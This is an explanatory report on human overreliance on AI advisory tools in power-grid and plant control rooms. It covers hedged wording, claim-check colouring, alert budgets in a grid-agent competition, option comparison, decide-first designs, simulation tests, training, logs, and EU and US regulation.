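### "I'm not sure, but"

A language model can hedge individual answers. Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

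Exact wording strongly affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), also from outside energy, lists how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

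All the percentages are multiples of 4, which is consistent with 25 judgements per phrase. If so, "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differ by four judgements, which could be chance, but the drop to 4% is far too large to be explained that way.

Such a strong reaction is harmful if the hedged answers are often right. Suppose a model begins 100 answers with "I'm not sure", and 60 of them are right. If people rely on only 4% of the 100 answers, they set aside about 58 right answers and 38 wrong ones. An engineer with a free afternoon can look up the answers and lose only time, but an operator whose line can carry its present load for just 15 minutes may not have time to replace a good recommendation.

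Hedging reduces overreliance efficiently only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. If a model hedged every answer, staff would accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and they would probably soon treat the hedges as a disclaimer. A calibrated number is clearer than a phrase, since two operators may understand "fairly sure" differently.

### Colouring sentences by support

VIPER's help page colours individual sentences according to the results of its automatic claim checker. Green means the reference text supports the sentence, and darker green means stronger support. Yellow means the text neither supports nor contradicts it. The page leaves a sentence uncoloured if the text contradicts it.

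Showing contradicted sentences as ordinary text is an odd choice, because they are the ones the engineer most needs to notice. If an answer gave 600 megawatts as a line's continuous rating and the manual gave 500, the sentence would have no highlight, and a reader would probably examine a harmless yellow sentence first. Red would be a more obvious colour for contradictions.

The automatic checker finds nearly all supported claims, but almost a quarter of the claims it marks as supported are not. Walker and colleagues grouped contradicted, irrelevant and undecidable claims together when they compared the checker with human judgement, so their results don't show how reliably it separates yellow sentences from uncoloured ones.

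The checker can also reject good text. In the trial with 16 descriptions of plant diagrams, it passed 11, and people accepted 10 of those. But people also accepted 4 of the 5 it rejected, so an engineer who investigated every rejection would have found only one real problem.

Green is misleading when the user chooses the wrong reference file, because VIPER uses that file both to help write the answer and to check it. If an engineer asked about cooling water but the file described a criticality warning system, an answer about radiation alarms could be entirely green.

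The colour-coding experiments that Yamani and colleagues mention in their June 2025 review were still under way, and the review gives no results. Eye-movement data from the experiments could show whether people skip green sentences, which would save them time but also make them miss any false claim the checker had approved.

### An alert budget for grid agents

The most detailed attempt to design warnings for grid operation comes from a 2021 competition. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules and results. The organisers included RTE and PNNL, and 100 people took part. Participants' software agents had to run a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios in five-minute steps. An automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. A scenario ended in failure if any customers lost power.

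An agent could alert an imaginary operator when it had little confidence in its own actions. Each alert named one of three areas of the grid where the agent expected trouble. The organisers treated the operator's attention as a budget:

- after an alert, the budget falls by 1
- after a step without an alert, it rises by 1.5/288, or 1.5 per day
- it can never exceed 3, and an agent can't send an alert that it can't afford

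An agent therefore needs 16 hours to earn back one alert.

The organisers assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem and take over. An alert counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. If t is the number of minutes between the alert and the failure, the score for that scenario is

alert score = 100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it named the wrong one. The table applies the formula to some examples.

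| What happens | Alert score |
|---|---|
| No failure, with or without alerts | 100 |
| Alert 35 minutes before failure, right area | 100 |
| Alert 35 minutes before failure, wrong area | 67 |
| Alert 20 minutes before failure, right area | 40 |
| Only alert comes 75 minutes before failure | −200 |
| No alert before failure | −200 |

The published scores for individual failures don't all match this formula, so the competition software may have used a slightly different version. The alert score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid the other 70%.

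Without the budget, an agent could guarantee a valid alert by sending one every 50 minutes, or about 29 a day, and the operator would learn nothing from them. The budget allows about 1.5 a day, so the agent has to save its alerts for when they are most likely to matter. A false alert uses up some of the budget but has no other penalty, so it lowers the agent's score only if too little budget is left when a real failure approaches.

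The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid alert before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. The winner's average alert score was about 52. An agent that completed the same number of scenarios but never sent an alert would have averaged 0, because its 16 scores of 100 and 8 scores of −200 would cancel out.

The winner planned up to four steps ahead and sent an alert only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. It sent 0.63 alerts per day and was almost always able to send another. The runner-up reacted to overloads more quickly, sent 0.78 per day and spent 10% of the time unable to send one. In one scenario, it used its last alert 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count. In the other six failures without a valid alert, the last alert came 10 minutes before the end, often just after the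 opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line.

Most of the winner's alerts were not followed by a failure. It ran the grid for about 132 simulated days in total, so it must have sent roughly 80 alerts, and only 5 failures had a valid alert. Some of the other alerts may have marked real difficulties that the agent then solved, but an operator would still have had to look into all of them.

Some of the good timing was also luck. Marot and colleagues found cases where the last alert in an agent's budget happened to come at a good moment, but the agent would probably have sent another if it could. They conclude that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

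They also tested simple alert rules on 24 month-long scenarios, with one agent that did nothing and another that searched for good actions by simulation. Both agents failed every scenario. The first rule triggered an alert when a line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a valid alert before 14 of the passive agent's failures but only 10 of the active agent's. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, which raised the figures to 21 and 13.

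A simple rule can predict a passive agent's failures because they have obvious causes. Once an agent is capable enough to solve the obvious problems, its remaining failures are harder to foresee. Energy companies could face the same difficulty with any tool, because each improvement tends to remove the errors that were easiest to warn about.

No operators took part in the competition, so it shows how well software can time its alerts but not whether people would act on them. The 35-minute target and the size of the budget were assumptions, and operators have less attention to spare when they are busy.

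Later grid assistants also predict failure. Lehna and Hassouna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, trained a model that correctly predicted in 87% of cases whether the simulated grid would survive or fail. AINETUS has a failure predictor too, but Bessa's slides for LF Energy list no limit on the number of alerts.

The scoring has moved away from warnings. In the 2026 competition linked to AI4REALNET, operating costs count for 80% of the score and the use of renewable energy for 20%, according to Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Their agent completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, and alerting an operator before it failed the other 19 would not have raised its score.

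### Too many warnings

The usual objection to warnings is that people ignore frequent ones. They do so for two reasons, which need different remedies.

Most of a predictor's warnings may be false even when its accuracy sounds high. Suppose a failure predictor is right in 87% of cases, both when the grid is about to fail and when it isn't, and failure threatens in 10 of every 1,000 hours. It will warn of about 9 of the 10 failures, but also give about 129 false warnings in the other 990 hours, so only about one warning in 16 is real. For half the warnings to be real, the predictor would have to give false ones in less than 1% of the uneventful hours.

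In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be true. An operator who did the same here would respond to about 6% of the warnings and miss most of the real ones.

The other reason is that true warnings can arrive too fast to read. During the accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive. If they had split the alarms equally, each would have had about five seconds per alarm. In such an alarm flood, operators need fewer alarms, with the most urgent first, and making the alarms more accurate would not help much.

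Marot and colleagues argued in 2020 that control rooms had reached this limit by adding screens and alarms one at a time. They proposed a single interface that would rank tasks and show only the information each one requires. An AI tool that adds its own warnings to the existing ones would make the problem worse.

The alert budget is strict by industrial standards. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guideline on alarm systems, treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable, or fewer than 144 a day. An AI tool that issued 1.5 alerts a day would add about 1% to that load.

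However, when alerts are rare and usually accurate, operators may come to assume that all is well unless they see one. This would make errors of omission more likely, as when FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working. The competition's best agent gave no valid alert before 3 of its 8 failures, and an operator who had learned to wait for its alerts would have had little reason to be watching at those times.

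## Interfaces that make the operator compare, decide first or test

An operator can ignore a warning and accept the AI's recommendation. Some interfaces make this harder by requiring the operator to first compare several options, decide before seeing the AI's answer, or test the recommended action in a simulation. Each step takes time, so a design that works well when planning the evening before may be useless once a line is overloaded.

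### Comparing options

Most decision support tools give one recommendation and explain it. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that this leaves people to accept or reject the tool's answer. He proposed evaluative AI, in which the software presents evidence for and against each option and the person chooses. For a faulty pump, the screen would list the readings that fit a worn bearing and those that don't, then do the same for a clogged intake. An engineer who saw that rising vibration fit both faults would know that it can't distinguish between them.

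TenneT's GridOptions applies this idea to switching plans. Viebahn and colleagues built the first version for a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where new solar parks have changed the power flows. In a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the bars. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two and reroutes the power.

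The software produces plans for the next day in five stages:

1. It calculates the line loadings for every permitted grid configuration in every hour, based on forecasts of generation and consumption. To save time it uses the DC approximation, which leaves out voltage.
2. It selects configurations that stay within the limits for many hours in a row.
3. It links these into day-long plans. It gives random weights to goals such as low loading and little switching, finds the best plans for those weights, and repeats this with many other weights.
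4. It groups the plans by the substations they switch and picks the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 plans in total.
5. It recalculates these plans with the slower and more accurate AC method, in the simulation software that TenneT uses for operations.

Picking good plans from each group is a form of quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for solutions that are both good and different from each other. The table uses invented numbers to show why the differences matter.

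| Plan | Highest loading after any single failure | Most couplers open at once | Switching times | Hours outside the normal configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 118% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 104% | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 97% | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 99% | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Plan B is at least as good as C in every column and better in two, so an optimiser that used only these numbers would discard C. But GridOptions may keep C if it switches different substations, because the operator might need it when a maintenance crew is working at one of B's substations. The choice between A and B is a trade-off, because A is simpler but breaks the N-1 rule.

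On the screen, the operator first chooses the day and the version of the data. An overview then shows the hours in which the normal configuration would overload a line, and a detailed table shows which lines are affected and by how much. Next, the operator adds alternative plans to the overview, picks a promising one and opens its detailed table. Finally, a drawing of each substation shows which switches to operate.

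Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested this interface in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator did 11 small tasks without failing any. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Task success averaged 90 out of 100. Trust averaged 69.2, which the researchers call moderate.

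Three of the eight then worked through broader tasks without step-by-step guidance. They rated usability at 91.7 out of 100 and workload at 0. Two of the three had been among the best performers in the first session, so they were likely to find the tool easy. The workload score may mean that the interface is very clear, but comparing plans takes some effort, so people who report none may not have compared much.

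The operators moved through the screens as the designers intended, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches a plan involved. But the life-support experiments showed that people can open the right displays without taking in the information on them.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge the test's most important limitation: it included no cases where the AI gave poor advice. The test therefore provides no evidence for their claim that showing several options reduces overreliance and underreliance. All the current users took part, so the scores describe that group well, but a larger group would not have filled this gap.

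### What a list of options can hide

Comparing plans can't reveal an error that affects all of them. If the forecast misses 70 megawatts of generation, all the plans based on it may be wrong, however carefully the operator chooses among them.

The list can also leave out the best plan. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of searching for plans on one heavily congested day in the Dutch grid, with about 39,000 possible configurations per hour. Within set limits on switching, the exact method found every plan that no other plan beats on all the goals, and these plans represented 83 distinct trade-offs. The evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies and recombines good plans, found only 9 of the 83.

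The evolutionary search missed every plan that kept all lines within their limits after any single failure. Some of these plans needed only one switching time. An operator who saw only the search results would have concluded that switching could not solve the problem, and might have paid power plants to change their output. The comparison did not include GridOptions, so it doesn't show how often that tool misses such plans.

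In its first deployment, GridOptions recalculated the loadings daily for a fixed shortlist of plans, which the developers expected to update about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators. Viebahn and colleagues gave two reasons for not producing a new list every day: the full search took too long, and operators need time to understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it. With a familiar list, operators are more likely to notice when a plan looks odd, but the list may not contain a good plan for an unusual day.

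The GridOptions developers considered a wait of about an hour acceptable for work done the evening before. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) gives the long computing time as the reason GridOptions works only a day ahead. Newer methods are faster. El Manyari (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, reports day-ahead plans in 4 to 7 minutes on historical TenneT data. Groeneveld and colleagues tested an exact method that takes less than 3 minutes, but only after a lengthy calculation of the loadings. Operators' reading time may soon matter more than computing time, but the GridOptions evaluation did not report reading time.

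### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees a recommendation first may look only for reasons to accept it. In a two-step design, the screen shows an overloaded line without a recommendation, and the operator enters an action. The tool then shows its recommendation, and the operator keeps the original action or changes it.

Making operators decide before they see the AI's suggestion is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three kinds in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online participants and a nutrition task unrelated to energy. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation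 straight away.

However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose an interface based on its operators' preferences could therefore reject the one that best protects against errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work the most.

A more recent experiment found the opposite effect on overreliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 online participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a suggestion for each student and was wrong about four. About half the participants saw the suggestion immediately, and the rest had to give their own answer first. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 1.6 times as high for those who answered first.

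Part of the problem may be that people sometimes make the same mistake as the AI. Participants who answered first were right 67% of the time before they saw the suggestion, and they switched to it 35% of the time when it contradicted them. If both rates also held for the four wrong suggestions, these participants would have accepted about 56% of them. They would have made the same mistake on their own in about 33% of cases and given up a right answer in about 23%.

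When there are only two possible answers, a person and an AI tool often make the same mistake by chance, and their agreement can make a wrong suggestion look confirmed. This is less likely in grid operation, where the operator chooses among thousands of configurations. But the operator and the tool could still make the same mistake for a shared reason, such as relying on the same bad forecast.

Spillner and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who had already thought about a case were more open to a second opinion. They also cite a study in which deciding first made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with the AI. The effect of deciding first evidently depends on the task and the people, and none of these experiments involved energy staff.

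Deciding first had no overall effect on reported trust, but overreliance was higher when participants decided first, whether or not they saw explanations. A trust questionnaire would therefore have missed the design's main effect. Among participants who saw explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 if they decided first and 3.09 if they didn't. Among those without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25 respectively. Across all participants, trust and agreement with the AI were only weakly correlated, at 0.25.

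Participants who decided first took 16.4 minutes for the whole session, compared with 13.8 for the others, a difference of about 10 seconds for each of the 15 students. Planning a switching action takes much longer than 10 seconds. The PNNL engineer who tested ACAT needed nearly 8 minutes to solve one of his grid problems without it.

A company could limit this burden by asking operators to decide first only when the AI's confidence is low, as Spillner and colleagues suggest. This would work only if the confidence score is reliable. Otherwise the tool would skip the extra step when the AI is confident but wrong, and operators are least likely to question those errors.

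### Testing the action in a simulation

Operators already test their own ideas in simulations. Koster observed an example at TenneT when the loading of a line rose to 110% although the forecast had shown no congestion. The senior operator looked for a backup plan but waited. At 120% he had to act, and he entered two possible switching actions into the control-room software, which calculated that neither would solve the problem.

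Changing the output of power plants would have taken too long, so the operator tested a third option, isolating part of the grid. The simulation showed that this would relieve the line but leave the area without N-1 security. He accepted that risk temporarily and then arranged for two producers to reduce their output. Afterwards he found that the cause was a plant that had declared an output of 0 megawatts but was producing 70.

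An AI tool can build the same test into its recommendations. In the eGridGPT proposal, a language model suggests actions, and software tries them on a simulated copy of the grid before the operator decides. The operator selects a proposed action, and the software applies it to the copy and calculates the flow on every line. It then removes one line, transformer or other element at a time and repeats the calculation. The result to look at first is

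worst loading = the highest value of (flow on a line after a failure / limit of that line)

for all lines and all the failures tested. If it is above 100%, the action breaks the N-1 rule, and the screen can show which line and which failure are responsible. The operator can then accept the action, change it or reject it.

The simulation catches only errors that it doesn't share with the AI tool.

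| What is wrong | Does the simulation catch it? |
|---|---|
| The action would overload a neighbouring line if a certain transformer failed | Yes, if the simulation includes that failure |
| The written explanation gives a loading of 85%, but the true figure is 97% | Yes, if the screen shows both numbers |
| The action would make the voltage too low | Only if the simulation uses the AC method and checks voltage limits |
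| A plant is producing 70 megawatts instead of the declared 0 | Only if the simulation uses live measurements |
| The grid model shows an open switch as closed | No, unless someone compares the model with live measurements |
| The database contains the winter limit for a line in July | No, if both programs use the same database |
| Nobody can operate the switch remotely | No, so the tool has to mark such switches separately |

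A small gap in a simulation's input can reverse its result. Suppose 60% of the undeclared plant's output flows over a line with a limit of 200 megawatts. A simulation based on the forecast gives a flow of 180 megawatts, or 90% of the limit. The plant's missing 70 megawatts add 42, so the true flow is 222 megawatts, or 111% of the limit. The simulation misses the overload even though it calculates correctly from the forecast.

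GridOptions has this weakness. It checks its plans with the more accurate AC method, which can correct errors from the DC approximation, but it uses the same forecast, so any forecast errors remain. Westerbeck and colleagues, who interviewed experts at European grid companies, also count voltage stability among the essential constraints on switching plans.

Shared errors also limit how much a better simulation can help. Suppose 50 of an AI tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 30 because of a poor search and 20 because of a bad forecast or grid model. A simulation that uses the same inputs might catch 95% of the 30 but none of the 20. About 21 or 22 wrong recommendations would then appear on the screen as having passed the test, and an operator who checked no further would accept them all.

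A second forecast could reveal some of the remaining errors. Before a test, the software could also calculate the present flows and compare them with live measurements. If the model can't reproduce those measurements, the operator has little reason to trust its prediction of what a switching action would do.

The test has to cover exactly what the operator will do, so the software should repeat it whenever someone changes the plan. The PNNL engineer made such a change when he skipped a step after his trial run.

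In a power plant, a simulation may test an action without testing the diagnosis behind it. For example, it might show that the plant can run safely without one of its cooling-water pumps, and an engineer could mistake that result for confirmation that the pump has a worn bearing. To test the diagnosis, the software would have to simulate both a worn bearing and an alternative cause, such as a clogged intake, and compare the expected readings for each with the real ones.

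Testing one action for the current hour takes far less computing than the full GridOptions process, which checks 20 to 30 plans for each of 24 hours. Koster's case shows that an operator can use such tests under pressure, but it is one incident from two half-shifts of observation. It doesn't show how often operators accept a wrong action that has passed the test.

### Five minutes, six hours or a day

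The time available determines which of these steps an operator can take. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes different designs for real-time, intraday and day-ahead work, based on two sessions in TenneT's control room. It describes a prototype screen but reports no test with operators.

Suppose the plant in Koster's case had declared its 70 megawatts, so that the forecast showed the overload a day in advance. The times in the table are assumptions, except for the 8 minutes, which come from the PNNL engineer.

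| Step | Time needed | 5 minutes before | 6 hours before | A day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 25 plans | 25 minutes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compare 2 prepared plans | 2 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work out a plan before seeing the AI's | 8 minutes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test one plan and read the result | 1 minute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A day ahead, comparing is the most useful step because forecasts still differ and it is too early to commit. In the proposed design, the operator sees several forecasts and picks two that disagree, for example one with strong sun and one with cloud. The tool looks for plans for each, and the operator then asks it to test each set of plans against the other forecast. A plan that works under both is less likely to fail because of the weather, though it could still fail if both forecasts assume the wrong output for a plant.

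Six hours ahead, the forecast is more reliable and the operator still has time to think first. In Koster and colleagues' design, the operator fixes the configuration of one substation and asks the tool to search for a second change that removes the remaining overload. The operator can repeat this to build a set of plans for different conditions. The tool then keeps checking the plans against new forecasts and alerts the operator if they are no longer enough.

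This comes close to a two-step design, because the operator makes part of the decision before the tool searches. But each choice restricts the search, so if the operator picks the wrong substation, every plan the tool returns will include that mistake. The tool could guard against this by also running an unrestricted search and showing the best result next to the operator's plan.

With five minutes left, the operator has no time to read 25 plans or work out a new one. The real-time design starts with existing plans and lets the operator limit a new search to one region and to less than five minutes. If an outage caused the overload, the tool also checks whether the grid could withstand a second failure. However, a search that used the full five minutes would leave no time to read the result or carry out the switching. It is probably safest to test one or two prepared plans on live measurements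 and choose between them.

Operators therefore have to prepare earlier, as the operator in Koster's case did by starting to look for a backup at 110%. In the real incident nobody could have prepared a day ahead, because the forecast contained no overload, and the operator noticed the problem in the live measurements. TenneT's forecasts ran only every one to three hours, and an AI tool that relied on them would have had no basis for suggesting a plan.

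## Training, procedures and legal duties

Operators can prepare for a tool's errors, as well as for overloads, by experiencing some of those errors in training. The experiments on this kind of training use the same life-support simulation in which students followed wrong diagnoses.

### Meeting failures in training

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid and warned them all that it could fail. For half the students, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. The other half trained with an aid that caught every fault.

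All the students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

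The groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed alarm fit 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, though the difference is still too large to put down to chance. By the second missed alarm, the groups performed alike. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others learned in training, but in a control room that first failure could lead to a blackout.

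The training didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses. They had learned to keep checking the system when the aid raised no alarm, but they still believed the aid when it named a fault. On average, both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on.

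A company therefore can't expect operators trained on one type of error to catch others. For a grid assistant, the exercises would have to include an overload the tool fails to report, a switching action that breaks the N-1 rule and a line rating taken from the wrong row.

Encountering a wrong diagnosis seems to help people guard against later ones, as it did in the experiment with 88 students. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of that experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that students who had seen an early failure did not take measurably longer to decide. More thorough checking therefore need not slow people down much, at least when each reading is a click away.

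*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, finds that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students who had seen a failure still followed the last wrong diagnosis. Even so, a large reduction in the bias is worthwhile.

In these experiments, participants faced the final error within about two hours of the failure meant to prepare them for it. The experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next training day, so a company that wants to rely on failure training should retest its staff after a few months.

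Instructors also have to avoid teaching the wrong error rate. An aid that misses two faults in ten during an exercise will look unreliable, and trainees may then reject good advice from a tool that is right 95% of the time. Telling them the tool's real record afterwards would reduce that risk. Some people may need the opposite correction. In the US nuclear regulator's simulator studies, Watkins and colleagues suggest that people who expect automation to be perfect may respond differently to it, and that training could target them.

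### Practice without the tool

The argument for regular practice without the tool is based on evidence of skill loss. Manzey and colleagues, for example, found a slight decline in manual control among students with the most automated aid. They did not test whether regular practice would have prevented this decline, so for AI tools in energy, regular practice remains a recommendation.

Manual practice can also produce useful data. CAISO's analysts, for example, need roughly 3.4 minutes to review an outage request by hand. Reviewing a random 5% of each day's 700 or so requests without seeing the AI's report would mean about 35 requests and two hours of work a day. CAISO could then compare the analysts' results with the AI's and find conflicts that the tool had missed and that would go unnoticed in ordinary work.

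### A second person's check

Two people catch more errors than one only if they don't make the same mistakes. The share of wrong recommendations that gets past both is

share missed by both = o₁ × o₂

where o₁ is the first person's overreliance rate and o₂ is the share of the errors accepted by the first person that the second also accepts. If each accepts 40% and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% get through. But if the second person sees the same screen with a colleague's approval on it, o₂ might be 80%, and then 32% get through.

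In a flight-simulation experiment from 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events the automation failed to report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that automation bias can affect teams.

Neither result rules out a better procedure. The second person could look at the grid before seeing the recommendation or the colleague's decision. This should make the two judgements less alike, but it takes more time, and no experiment has tested it with energy staff and an AI tool.

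### Logs of accepted and overridden advice

A company can estimate overreliance in daily work from a log if each entry records the data the tool used, the recommendation and explanation on the screen, the operator's decision and the time. Someone then has to work out which recommendations were wrong.

The operator in the earlier example accepted 971 of 1,000 recommendations and overrode 29. The company could recheck all 29 overrides and a random 200 of the acceptances. Suppose it finds 10 wrong recommendations among the overrides and 8 among the sampled acceptances. Scaled to all 971 acceptances, the 8 become about 39, so the operator accepted an estimated 39 of 49 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 80%. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 63% to 88%, because the estimate depends on only 8 sampled errors, but it is still far more informative than the 97.1% agreement rate.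 The estimate will be too low if the reviewers overlook some of the same errors as the operator.

Logging overrides can also change how often operators make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task outside energy. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Many logging systems would naturally require a typed reason for each override but only one click to accept, which makes bad advice easier to accept than to reject. Asking for reasons after a random sample of both acceptances and overrides would avoid this.

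There is no experiment showing that such logs reduce overreliance. For now they are a way of measuring it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

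Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. The Act does not require providers to measure overreliance or keep it below a set rate.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures. A grid tool's provider might therefore have to state that the tool checks line loading but not voltage. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

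When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for any other use, including power grids.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. A system already in service when the duties start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly.

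### When is an advisory tool a safety component?

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so it does not cover every AI tool in an energy company. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

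Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, narrows this for critical infrastructure. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves.

Software that warns of dangerous overloads probably fits this description, but a building manager's demand forecast probably doesn't, because it concerns a customer's consumption and a mistake mainly costs money.

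A tool that recommends switching actions is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that it helps the company use the grid cheaply, and that an operator and automatic protection equipment can stop a bad recommendation from causing damage. But the tool is also meant to keep lines within their limits, and an operator who accepts a bad plan could leave the grid one failure away from a cascade. The tool could still be high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because Article 14 expressly covers high-risk systems that only make recommendations.

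Under Article 6, even a listed system can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and has a limited role, such as doing preparatory work for an assessment or improving the result of a completed human activity. Software that only checks a plan the operator has already made might therefore be exempt, but software that proposes the plan might not be. The supplier has to document why it thinks an exemption applies.

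### US rules and guidance

The United States has binding rules on control rooms and operators, most of which predate the AI tools now available. The table separates these rules from documents that only advise or inform.

| Document | Status | Relevance to overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulation 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii) | Binding on the applicants it covers | Control room designs must reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles |
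| Nuclear review guides NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 | Guidance | Describe how reviewers assess human factors programmes and displays |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) research letters | Neither binding nor guidance | Report simulator experiments |
| Reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Binding once federal regulators approve them | Cover operator training and alarm failures |
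| NERC white papers | Advice | Discuss AI in real-time grid operation |
| New York's order of September 2026 | Binding on the state's utilities | Requires reports on AI use |

The nuclear rule gives reviewers a reason to ask how a new display affects operators, but it contains no test for AI advice. The NRC's human factors guidance is detailed, but according to Watkins and colleagues, much of its basis comes from fields such as aviation and defence or from operating experience, with only limited data from nuclear experiments. The simulator programme is meant to supply the missing nuclear data.

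The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 is meant to prepare the agency's staff to review AI applications. Its levels of autonomy range from software that assists a human decision to software that acts without a person. These levels help reviewers sort applications, but a low level does little to rule out overreliance, since a person can accept every suggestion from a purely advisory tool.

NERC's binding standards already address one of the failures in the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy's operators were not notified that their alarm processor had stopped working, and standard TOP-010 requires grid companies to have a monitor that alerts operators to such a failure. That monitor would not alert them if an AI tool ran normally but left out an overload. Another standard, PER-005, requires companies to train operators for their real-time tasks. A company could include wrong AI recommendations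 in that training, though the standard doesn't require this.

State regulators have started by finding out which AI tools utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file reports on AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The first reports are due within 60 days. The review covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

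The commission wants to know which types of AI the utilities use and how, and will use the answers to decide what rules it needs. Its staff pointed to the risk of failures and misconfigured systems, and the concerns behind the review include fabricated information. To learn how often employees accept a fabricated answer, the commission would have to ask for test results or reviewed logs, because an inventory of AI uses will not include this.

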